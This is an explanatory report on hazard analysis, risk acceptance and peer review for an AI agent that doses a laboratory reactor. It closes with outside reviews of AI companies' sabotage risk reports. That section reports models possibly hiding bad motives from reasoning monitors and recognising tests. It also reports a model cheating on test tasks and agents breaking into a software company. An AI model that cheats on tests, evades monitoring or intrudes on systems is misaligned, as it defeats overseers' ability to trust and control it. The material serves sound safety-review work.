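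| Design | Calculation | Overheatings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter and trip fail independently | 200 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Limiter and trip share a thermocouple that fails 1 time in 100 | 200 × 0.01 × 0.01 | At least 0.02 |
| The agent also uses that thermocouple, and doses too fast whenever it reads low | 200 × 0.01 | About 2 |

Sharing the thermocouple makes overheating at least 100 times as frequent, or about once in 50 years. The figure is "at least" 0.02 because the limiter and trip can also fail for other reasons. The last row is worse because the failure that disables the protections also causes the dangerous command. If the thermocouple reads low, an agent that trusts it concludes that it can dose faster, and neither the limiter nor the trip will stop it.

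Analysts call this a common cause. A power supply, a software update or a technician who miscalibrates both devices could have the same effect. Supplying a false low reading to the whole system would reveal the problem, but testing the limiter and trip separately, each with a good thermocouple, would not.

An agent may retry a rejected command, and the limiter's failure rate applies to each attempt. If the limiter fails at random 1 time in 100 and the agent sends the command 50 times, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. The calculation needs either a limit on retries or a count of all the commands.

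It also covers only one way the reactor can overheat. If the cooling fails during 1 run in 10,000, and nothing else can then keep the reactor below 80 °C, that adds 200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.02 overheatings a year, 100 times the figure for the independent design. The laboratory would gain almost nothing from a better limiter until it dealt with the cooling failures.

To place a calculated probability in the risk matrix, the laboratory has to translate it into words. A probability of 0.0002 a year gives a chance of about 1 in 500 over a reactor life of ten years, which is clearly Remote ("unlikely, but possible"). With a Catastrophic severity, the risk is Serious. With the shared thermocouple, the chance is nearly 1 in 5. One analyst could call that Remote, which makes the risk Serious, while another could call it Occasional, which makes the risk High. The Department of Defense requires programs to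 document the numbers that define these words. A laboratory should choose the numbers before it does the calculation, so that nobody can pick the definition that gives the better rating. It may also lower the probability to account for overheatings that don't burst the vessel or that happen when the room is empty, but it needs evidence for any such reduction.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

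The layers calculation is a small case of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate the likelihood of chains of events, such as those that could damage a nuclear reactor's core. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI. They focus mainly on harm to society, so their scope is much wider than one laboratory.

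Assessors start with a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider what harm would become possible if it rose to its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They then write out the steps that lead from the AI system to that harm. They include harm that could occur because the AI is good at something dangerous, as well as harm from its mistakes.

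For each chain, the assessors choose one of six severity levels and a likelihood band. They use bands because exact probabilities would suggest false precision. They also record their evidence and assumptions. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

The written assumptions may be more valuable than the report card. A reviewer can inspect the wiring to dispute the claim that "the limiter and the trip fail independently", but has little to check in a likelihood rating of "Remote" given without its assumptions.

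Bands still leave uncertainty, which grows as steps are combined. Suppose an assessor knows only that each of three steps has a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the steps are independent, the likelihood of the whole chain lies between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million, a thousandfold range that would be wider still for a longer chain. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety policies for sorting risks into coarse categories, an objection that partly applies to their own bands. They would presumably reply that their bands have numerical limits and written reasons.

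The framework has little track record. In 2025 the spreadsheet was an alpha version in its first user tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the framework as one of a few efforts to apply established risk methods to the most capable AI systems, and finds such use "comparatively limited" overall. Wisakanto also co-authored that paper, so the citation isn't an independent endorsement.

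Leveson and Thomas are right to distrust such probabilities as absolute figures, so the estimate that the reactor will overheat once in 5,000 years should not be relied on. Such estimates are more useful for comparing two designs than for proving that either is safe. In the same calculation, a second thermocouple reduces the risk far more than a better limiter does, and this would still be true if every failure rate were wrong by a factor of three.

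### Who accepts the remaining risk

Someone must still decide whether the calculated remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Department of Defense's standard, an authorised person must accept the risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. Defence policy determines who has that authority. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must formally agree first. In a test, this representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people and equipment at risk, and has a rank equivalent to that of the person accepting the risk.

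The requirement for agreement is worth copying. The laboratory manager, who makes the decision about the dosing agent, also wants the day's runs finished, and it is the technicians who stand beside the reactor. So someone of similar seniority who is responsible for the technicians' safety should have to agree. The agent's developer can supply evidence but shouldn't make the decision, and neither should the agent.

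Besides the matrix rating, the manager needs a record of the risk with and without each protection, the assumptions that would change the rating if they were wrong, and any analysis the engineers couldn't complete. The record should also identify the exact equipment and software, including the model version, because the manager's acceptance covers only that configuration. If later evidence shows that the risk is higher than the manager believed, the standard requires a new decision.

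On these figures, the manager should refuse the design with the shared thermocouple. Separate thermocouples would reduce overheatings from excessive doses to 0.0002 a year, but the cooling failure would still cause 0.02 a year. The manager should refuse that design too, until the laboratory has a way to make the reactor safe without waiting 15 minutes for the operator.

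## How a formal peer review is carried out

The laboratory manager's decision about the dosing agent can only be as good as the hazard analysis behind it. Analysts who overlooked a hazard will often overlook it again when they reread their own work, so other people have to check it. That check counts as formal peer review only if it has seven parts:

- A fixed version. The reviewers all read version 2 of the analysis, say, and nobody edits it in the meantime. Otherwise they may approve a page that changed after they read it.
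- Qualified reviewers. For each subject in the analysis, at least one reviewer knows enough to recognise a mistake.
- Stated independence. The record shows who employs the reviewers, whom they report to, and whether they helped to design the task.
- Criteria. The reviewers know beforehand what the analysis must contain, such as a scenario for every unsafe command.
- Written findings. Each finding identifies a passage or an omission and explains why it matters.
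- A recorded answer to each finding. The analysts correct the problem or give reasons for leaving it.
- Authority to hold the work. The task can't start while a serious finding is open.

When a colleague skims the analysis and replies "looks good", the review has at most one of the seven required parts, a qualified reviewer. A busy laboratory may also be tempted to count one of several similar activities as formal peer review.

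| Activity | What people decide | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time approval | Whether the agent may carry out one plan, such as today's doses | Whether the limits used to judge the plan are right |
| Testing | Whether the agent or equipment behaves as required in chosen conditions | Conditions that neither the analysts nor the testers thought of |
| Audit | Whether staff followed the required procedure | Whether the result is correct: a team can follow every step of STPA and still leave the notebook off its map |
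| Journal refereeing | Whether a paper deserves publication | Whether the experiment is safe to run, which an editor has no power to prevent |
| Regulator's licence | Whether the law permits the activity | Often the details, for which a regulator may rely on a peer review |

### Software inspection

Michael Fagan of IBM published the procedure for software inspection in 1976. UC Irvine's *Walkthroughs vs. Inspections* gives it five steps, and Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, adds planning as a sixth:

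1. Planning. A moderator checks that the document is ready, chooses the inspectors and assigns their roles.
2. Overview. The team hears an explanation of the document and its background.
3. Preparation. Each inspector reads the document alone, with a checklist of likely faults.
4. Inspection meeting. A reader leads the team through the document piece by piece. The inspectors point out defects, and a recorder writes them down.
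5. Rework. The author corrects the defects.
6. Follow-up. The moderator confirms that the corrections are right and that no issue remains open.

The University of Pittsburgh's *Inspection* specifies that the meeting is for detecting faults, not correcting them. Once a group starts to design a fix, such as a better interlock, it tends to stop looking for other faults. NASA's *Instructional Handbook for Formal Inspections* (2013) has a separate stage for discussing fixes, the "third hour", between the meeting and the rework.

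Less formal reviews usually lack a follow-up step. In UC Irvine's comparison, a walkthrough consists only of reading and group discussion, so nobody has to confirm that the author fixed anything. NASA makes the moderator responsible for verifying the rework.

Under the 2008 edition of IEEE 1028, an engineering standard for software reviews and audits, nobody who manages a member of the inspection team may take part in the inspection, and the document's author can't lead it. At the end, the team accepts the document with at most minor corrections, accepts it once someone has verified the corrections, or decides to inspect it again.

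Inspection suits a table of unsafe control actions because a team can read it row by row. But this method tends to miss hazards that were left out of the table. If no row mentions the sampling port, reading the table won't prompt the team to consider it. The checklist therefore needs questions about omissions, such as who touches the reactor during a run, and at least one inspector should look at the reactor itself.

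### Peer review of nuclear risk assessments

Owners of American nuclear plants use probabilistic risk assessments to support requests to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Two engineering societies, ASME and ANS, publish a standard for these assessments, which requires a peer review. The industry's policy organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute, writes the guidance on how to conduct one. A working draft that Anderson (2018) sent to the NRC from the institute still has the regulator's comments in its margins. The review it describes runs as follows:

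1. The owner compares its own assessment with the standard and gives the reviewers the result, along with information about the plant.
2. The reviewers, a team of engineers and other specialists who are qualified as a group, study this material before they visit.
3. On site, they walk through the relevant parts of the plant and examine the results, including how much these change when an assumption changes. They brief the owner every day.
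4. The team agrees how well the assessment meets each requirement and records problems and strengths as "facts and observations".
5. The owner comments on the report, and the team delivers the final version.

The draft combines a broad look at the whole assessment with a deeper look at the parts that give reviewers reason for concern. One NRC commenter objected that the reviewers were supposed to examine every requirement reasonably well. For an agent's task, it makes sense to read every unsafe command and then trace those that could kill someone to the wiring and the code, because giving every command equal time would leave too little for the most dangerous ones.

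Reviewers grade their observations. A "finding" is a problem that the owner must address for the assessment to be technically adequate, while a "suggestion" is an improvement that adequacy doesn't require. Without grades, readers can miss a problem that should stop the work because it is buried in a long list of comments.

For years, the industry had clearer rules for making findings than for closing them. NRC (2014) acknowledged that no explicit guidance existed on closure, because the guidance covered how to use findings in a particular application. An owner could leave a finding open and explain in each application why it made no difference. The NRC's *Staff Expectations for an Industry Facts and Observations Independent Assessment Process* came out of an effort to improve this by having independent assessors judge whether the owner had resolved a finding. By November 2020, the NRC's advisory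 committee briefing *RG 1.200, Revision 3* (2020) emphasized closing findings about newly developed methods before anyone uses those methods, rather than justifying leaving them open. A laboratory should follow the same rule, since much of what it does with an AI agent will be new.

The team's competence can also be challenged. The NRC considers reviewers qualified if they have enough depth and breadth of experience in the areas they review, and the industry's guidance asks them to include their résumés in the final report. Even so, questions about qualifications have sometimes arisen after a review was complete, which is late to discover that the team lacked expertise it needed.

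The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) lets the regulator's staff rely on the peer review instead of reviewing the basic assessment in depth. They can then concentrate on key assumptions and on areas that concerned the peer reviewers. This avoids duplicated effort but makes it harder for the regulator to catch anything the peer reviewers missed. Some of the NRC's own staff had doubts about the process. A margin comment on the 2018 draft, responding to a stated hope that reviews would become more consistent, suggested that an industry still striving for this after almost 20 years was "perhaps doing something fundamentally wrong".

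### Functional safety assessment and independence

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable systems that protect people, such as the temperature trip on the reactor. It requires a functional safety assessment, in which independent assessors judge whether the protections achieve the safety the hazard analysis calls for. The assessors plan the scope, examine the evidence from each stage of the project, and recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* says the assessment must happen "before the hazards are introduced", which for the dosing agent means before anyone connects the reagent.

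The standard is unusually specific about independence. As ABB explains, the requirement depends on how bad the consequences of a failure could be or on the safety integrity level (SIL), and also on the stage of the project. The SIL is a scale from 1 to 4 for how reliably a protection must work. A protection that acts only when needed may fail up to 1 time in 10 at SIL 1, but no more than 1 time in 10,000 at SIL 4. Consequences determine the independence needed for the early stages, including the hazard analysis, and the SIL determines it for the design of the protection itself. In the 2010 edition, the minimums are:

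| Possible consequence | SIL | Who must assess |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | A separate person |
| One death, or serious permanent injury | 2 | A separate person, or a separate department if the work is new or complex |
| Several deaths | 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the work is new or complex |
| Very many deaths | 4 | A separate organisation |

A burst reactor could kill the technician beside it, so the dosing agent belongs in the second row. The laboratory has little experience with language models that control reactors, and the design is new and complex, so a separate department should review the hazard analysis. If the laboratory considered only the temperature trip, which fails 1 time in 100 and so reaches only SIL 1, it might wrongly conclude that one separate person was enough.

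A company's own assessment body can count as a separate organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the project, according to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, which draws on the standard. A small company may have to use outsiders even when only an independent person is required.

The related standard for the process industries, IEC 61511, is less strict about independence. According to ABB, it does not consider consequences or SIL when setting how independent an assessor must be. A laboratory that runs chemical reactions could therefore pick whichever standard makes its review easier, so its record should name the standard and explain the choice. Independence also has a drawback, because an assessor from another organisation may not know that technicians take samples mid-run.

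### Health care in England

England's health service has two standards for the clinical safety of software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, to oversee the analysis. The central record is a hazard log. For an AI product that summarises appointments, one entry might be "the summary omits an allergy", with its causes, the possible harm to the patient, the controls, the evidence that they work and a risk rating. A safety case report then presents the argument, based on the log, that the product is safe enough.

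This system gives each product two analyses, because the hospital has to consider its own staff and computers as well as the manufacturer's evidence. But it doesn't guarantee a peer review. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists "reviewing or developing" the safety case and the hazard log among the officer's possible duties, and someone who develops these documents can't also be their independent reviewer.

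Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, some products get a further check, in which a central clinical safety group reviews the plan, the safety case and the log. The group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" only after signing off the evidence. This is much closer to formal peer review because the reviewers can also block a release.

NHS England's publications are inconsistent about the legal force of the standards. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, on a website that advises developers of AI and other digital products, describes DCB0129 as legally required. *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker duty, under which health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards. Parliament replaced that phrase in the underlying law with "must comply" from 7 July 2025 and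 extended the law to IT suppliers from 5 February 2026. But the current standards date from 2018, and NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions. The review's account is more convincing because it follows the legislation step by step. A supplier would still be unwise to rely on the weaker duty, since a hospital can refuse to buy a product without the documents the standards require.

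NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements and identified AI governance as a gap. They also found the current means of enforcing the standards too weak. NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and it plans to publish the responses and a proposed approach before it changes the standards.

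AI products therefore go through standards that NHS England itself considers inadequate for them. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that the standards suit software with fixed logic and assume that it behaves consistently. The criticism is fair. A hazard log works well for listing a hazard such as an omitted allergy, but a test of last month's model, entered in the log as evidence, may not show how this month's model behaves.

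### The reviewers and documents an agent's task needs

No single specialist can check the whole analysis of an agent's task, so it works well to follow the nuclear industry and use a team that is qualified as a group. One person can cover two subjects if they know both well.

| Expertise | A question about the dosing agent | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical process | How much heat can the reagent release if the cooling stops? | Heat measurements, piping and wiring drawings |
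| Agent software | What can the agent do beyond its listed tools? | Instructions given to the model, code of the tools, model version, an exported list of permissions |
| Security | Who can put text where the agent will read it? | Every source the agent reads, user accounts, network diagram |
| Human factors | Would an operator notice a wrong dose in time? | Screens, alarm messages, shift patterns |
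| Operations | What do technicians do that the written procedure leaves out? | Procedures, maintenance records, reports of past incidents |

Every reviewer needs the full hazard analysis with its assumptions, the task description, a diagram of who commands what, and the test results, including failures. Reviewers should also see plans the agent wrote during trials, because the designers' description may make its behavior look more orderly than it is. If the model's supplier won't disclose when it replaces the model, the reviewers should record that as a finding rather than assume the model stays the same.

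Operations is the hardest subject to cover independently. The laboratory's own technicians know the work best, but they report to the manager who wants the agent running. A technician from another robotic laboratory could serve as the reviewer and interview them in private.

### A review of the dosing agent

In the invented laboratory, the manager has refused the earlier designs, and the analysts have written version 2. It caps the pump at 5 mL/min, gives the limiter and the temperature trip separate thermocouples, stops the pump when the sampling port is open, and adds a backup coolant supply. Five reviewers from other departments examine it. They agree to grade a finding as major if it could lead to a death or serious injury, or if the analysis is wrong about what the agent can do. Nobody may run the task with reagent while a major finding is open. The analysts can decline to act on a minor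 finding if they give an acceptable reason.

| Finding | Grade | Analysts' answer | Evidence for closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup coolant valve needs electricity to open, so a power cut disables the main cooling and its backup together | Major | Fit a valve that a spring opens when the power fails | Power-cut tests on the real reactor |
| The agent can write to the notebook, a permission missing from the task description | Major | Remove the permission | A new list of permissions and a failed attempt to write |
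| The operator's screen shows the agent's summary in large type and the independent temperature reading in a corner | Minor | No change, because no protection depends on the operator | The reason, recorded as an assumption |

The process engineer found the valve problem by asking the technicians what usually stops the cooling, and they said power cuts. The analysts had listed failure of the main cooling and failure of the backup as separate events, but the wiring drawing showed that one power cut could cause both.

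The analysts ordered the new valve and asked the reviewers to close the finding, but the reviewers refused until they had seen the valve work. Technicians filled the reactor with water at 60 °C and used an electric heater on a separate supply to warm it by 2 °C a minute, as the reaction would without cooling. To pass the test, the water had to stay below 70 °C after they cut the power. The valve opened at once, but trapped air delayed the coolant by 6 minutes, and the water reached 72 °C. The technicians added a vent to the line and repeated the test three times. The highest temperature in the three repeats was 64 °C, so the reviewers closed the finding.

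The software engineer found the notebook permission by comparing the task description with the list exported from the agent's account. The agent saved a summary after each run and read the notebook before the next one, so it could take its own earlier mistake for laboratory advice. The analysts wanted to downgrade the finding to minor because the limiter holds the pump at 5 mL/min whatever the notebook contains. The reviewers kept it as major because technicians also read the notebook, and a wrong concentration there could lead one of them to load a stronger reagent. The limiter doesn't control the reagent's strength. If the two sides had still disagreed, the head of safety, who doesn't report to the laboratory manager, would have decided.

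The human factors specialist accepted the analysts' argument that the screen didn't need to change because an operator 15 minutes away couldn't prevent an overheating. The finding reopens if that stops being true, or if the laboratory later removes another protection because "the operator is watching".

The analysts put the corrections into version 3. The reviewers check the changed pages, then lift the hold on condition that the agent runs only on this reactor, with the approved reagent, the named model version, the 5 mL/min cap and no write access to the notebook. The hold returns if any of these changes. The manager must still accept or refuse the residual risk, and may refuse a task the reviewers have released.

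## What peer review finds and what it misses

The five reviewers in the invented laboratory found two major problems that the analysts had missed, but an invented review isn't evidence that real ones work. If peer review works, independent reviewers should find hazards that the analysts overlooked and correct confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. Their ability to find hazards is easier to measure, because a researcher can give them a document with known defects and count how many they find.

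### Experiments on software inspection

In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) report that peer reviews of software caught between 31% and 93% of defects in the studies they cite, with a median of about 60%. A typical review is therefore well worth doing, but it still misses about four in ten defects.

In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested what makes a review better. Working in teams of three, 48 graduate students reviewed the written requirements for two small systems, one of them a car's cruise control. Each student read alone before the team met. Some had no guidance, some used a checklist of general questions, and some followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one particular class of fault.

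The scenario teams found roughly a third more faults than the others. The checklist teams did no better than the teams without guidance. Meetings brought no net gain either, because the teams found some new faults in discussion but failed to record about as many that a member had already found alone.

Meetings may still reduce false alarms. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) also found that meetings did not significantly increase the number of defects found, but the groups that met reported fewer false alarms. In a hazard analysis, wasting time on a false alarm is much less serious than missing a hazard that could kill someone. Reviewers should therefore submit their findings in writing before they meet, and the record should include any findings that the meeting rejects.

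In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection of code for a commercial product. They drew the reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers and sometimes had a second team inspect the same code. Neither the number of reviewers nor the use of a second team significantly changed how well the inspections detected defects. The experiment may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit, but it gives little support to the idea that adding a fourth, similar reviewer makes a review much more effective.

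These results support dividing the subjects among the dosing agent's five reviewers. Five people with the same general checklist would probably duplicate much of each other's work.

The detection rates may not apply to hazard analysis, where a serious fault is often the omission of a hazard. Reviewers probably find fewer than 60% of these omissions.

### Estimating how many hazards are left

A researcher who planted the defects knows how many there were. A laboratory doesn't, but it can make an estimate from two reviewers who work separately, as Potts and colleagues did with their two warfarin workshops. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 hazards, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the hazards, the total is:

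12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different hazards, which leaves 4 that neither reviewer found.

The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a hazard the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. This is rarely true, because some hazards are easier for everyone to find. In the invented figures below, 10 hazards are obvious and 20 are hard to see.

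| Hazards | Real number | Each reviewer's chance of finding one | Found by each reviewer, on average | Found by both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 80% | 8 | 6.4 |
| Hard to see | 20 | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |
| All | 30 | | 12 | 7.2 |

The formula gives an estimate of 12 × 12 / 7.2 = 20 hazards, but there are 30. The laboratory would believe about 3 hazards remained when about 13 did. Hazards that neither reviewer could find, such as one that appears in no document, don't affect the estimate.

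People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

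*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) tested formulas that estimate how many defects a piece of software contains. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low.

The formula can also overestimate the total when reviewers look for different things, as a process engineer and a security specialist do, because they will have few hazards in common. Small counts make the estimate less reliable. If the two reviewers in the first example had 5 hazards in common, the estimate would be 24, and with 7 it would be 17. A disagreement about whether "pump runs too fast" and "excess dose" are the same hazard could change the number in common.

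A laboratory has good reason to do another review if the estimate of remaining hazards is high, but it can't rely on a low estimate, because the reviewers may all have missed the same kinds of hazards.

### Real reviews of safety analyses

Real safety analyses provide weaker evidence than the experiments do. The evidence here comes from individual cases in which nobody knows how many hazards there were to find, and famous cases are not typical. The cases are still relevant to the second part of the claim, that reviewers correct unjustified confidence.

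In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, an early probabilistic risk assessment that put the risk to the public from reactor accidents very low. A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study and published its findings in the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (1978). The group couldn't determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

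The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how independent checking can fail. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of a government investigation by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably reached a hot-air duct and ignited.

The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to find this kind of danger. BAE Systems prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet gave the ministry the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without properly checking the work. He also found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway,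 because it had flown for decades. In his judgement, a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

On paper, the Nimrod review had a separate organisation, a defined role and a signature, but it had no one who read the analysis, compared it with the aircraft and refused to sign while hazards were unresolved. It left the Ministry of Defence with a document that seemed to justify more confidence in the aircraft, although the fire hazard was unchanged.

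In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call a safety activity blind if it makes people more confident that a system is safe but could not have revealed that it was dangerous. A laboratory can check for this before a review starts by asking what result would stop the work. If the reviewers get the analysis a day before start-up, with the reagent already loaded and no time to fix anything, there may be no such result.

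A review with no findings is hard to interpret, because a good analysis and an inattentive reviewer can both produce one. Planting errors in the analysis, as suggested earlier for DOE's AI-written drafts, can help show which is more likely. If the reviewers catch only two of ten planted errors, their failure to find others is little evidence that the analysis is good, but it is stronger evidence if they catch nine. However, people can only plant the kinds of error they already know about.

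### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system can read every row of a hazard table without getting tired, but it may get facts about the plant wrong. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, discusses using language models to help engineers estimate how likely people are to make mistakes in a plant. He warns that a model may invent details of the plant or assume that a procedure contains a step the model has never seen.

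Hildebrandt's remedy is to give agents narrow roles, with one applying the method, a second checking the evidence and a third checking the numbers. The reviewing agent must identify the exact entry it disputes and the kind of problem, such as missing evidence or a misuse of the method. It might list every claim about the plant that the supplied documents don't support. Hildebrandt would use these reviews at a few points, such as the list of critical tasks, and would leave a human analyst responsible for accepting or rejecting each objection.

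Hildebrandt also suggests testing the agents on cases that omit something they need, such as a page of the procedure, to see whether they report the gap or fill it with plausible text. This is a sensible test because filling the gap is the most dangerous failure. But the paper is a proposal with a worked example, so it doesn't report how often the agents catch errors. Hildebrandt classes the agents' work as a challenge to a draft, not as accepted peer review.

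His main reason for caution is that agents built on the same model share its blind spots. Copies of one model give somewhat different answers because of the random sampling described earlier, so running several can catch a slip that one copy makes by chance. It won't catch a mistake learned in training, such as the assumption that a pump always carries out the last command, because every copy had the same training.

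The overlap estimate makes a review by copies of the same reviewer look especially thorough. Suppose two copies each find 12 hazards and 11 are the same. The formula estimates a total of 12 × 12 / 11, or about 13 hazards, and the two lists together already contain 13. The laboratory would conclude that it had found nearly every hazard, even though the second copy added little independent review.

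Models from different companies are less alike, but they aren't independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if each had picked at random from three wrong answers. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors.

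The dosing agent and the reviewing agent could also make the same mistake if both read the notebook, since its outdated advice to subtract 10 °C could mislead both of them. An attacker's text could do the same. A laboratory that uses an AI reviewer should therefore choose a different model from the one that runs the task, keep untrusted text away from the reviewer where possible, and count its comments as extra findings without reducing the number of human reviewers.

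### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies have begun to write safety analyses of their own models, and outsiders have reviewed some of them in unusual detail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that describe ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and argue that each is unlikely. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, has reviewed several of these reports. The table covers three reviews.

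| Subject and date of review | What METR received beyond the public text | Main dispute | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | The model might hide bad motives without reasoning about them in writing | METR's open issues fell from 23 to 12, and Anthropic revised what it had written about training |
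| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The model might recognise tests as tests, and little evidence put a limit on its abilities | METR removed two significant and six minor issues |
| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Survey questions, an internal review, some monitoring results | A survey of 16 employees couldn't support the conclusion | METR removed one significant and one minor issue in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections |

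METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provides the best evidence that review works. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's staff can check that text for signs of bad intentions. The check only works if training hasn't taught the model to leave such signs out. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

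Nobody could have found that mistake by reading the report, because only Anthropic could look up the relevant fact. METR listed the assumptions that its judgement depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. A laboratory could do the same with the company that hosts its model, starting by asking whether the company will announce version changes.

METR still had to take some answers on trust. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into the models. It had permission to interview staff who hadn't seen the company's answers, which is a good way to catch misstatements, but had done only one interview by the time it published. The number of issues fell from 23 to 12, and some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the old ones had gone. But an issue can disappear because of a clearer explanation, with no change to the model or its safeguards.

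METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also used METR's own results. METR had caught Claude Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its test tasks, compared with five for the model's predecessor, though it hadn't checked both models in the same way. The cheating made the reviewers doubt that Anthropic's tests would have revealed every similar problem. Anthropic also told them that one of its experiments was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious work unnoticed. This reassured METR about that result but made it slightly more worried about mistakes in the others.

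Both 2026 reviews mention the survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this.

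METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with this survey. The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a person who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box. The form introduced the question by referring to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly gave the lower answer. The accurate result was therefore 15 people below 50% and one without a direct answer.

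This survey comes close to what Rae and Alexander describe. Five people gave worrying answers, so it wasn't completely blind, but its wording and follow-up both made a reassuring result more likely. METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. In the third, it called the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed without other evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) recommends that people read its original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first published it, before the version that assumes corrections.

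Months of public use are legitimate evidence, but reviewers have that evidence only after deployment. The dosing agent has no safety record before its first run. METR finished its review after Anthropic had released the model and had no power to block the release, so these reviews test the reasoning in a report but don't act as a checkpoint.

Anthropic could also veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It didn't use the veto, and METR could tell the public that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. In the March review, METR rephrased one minor point to protect confidential information. Even so, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers can't tell whether that affected the text.

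METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from agents that the companies use internally. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing from the public version that was important to its conclusions. A similar statement would be useful in any review of confidential work.

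### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The pledge addresses the problem the evaluator METR had in 2025, when it depended on what Anthropic chose to send.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

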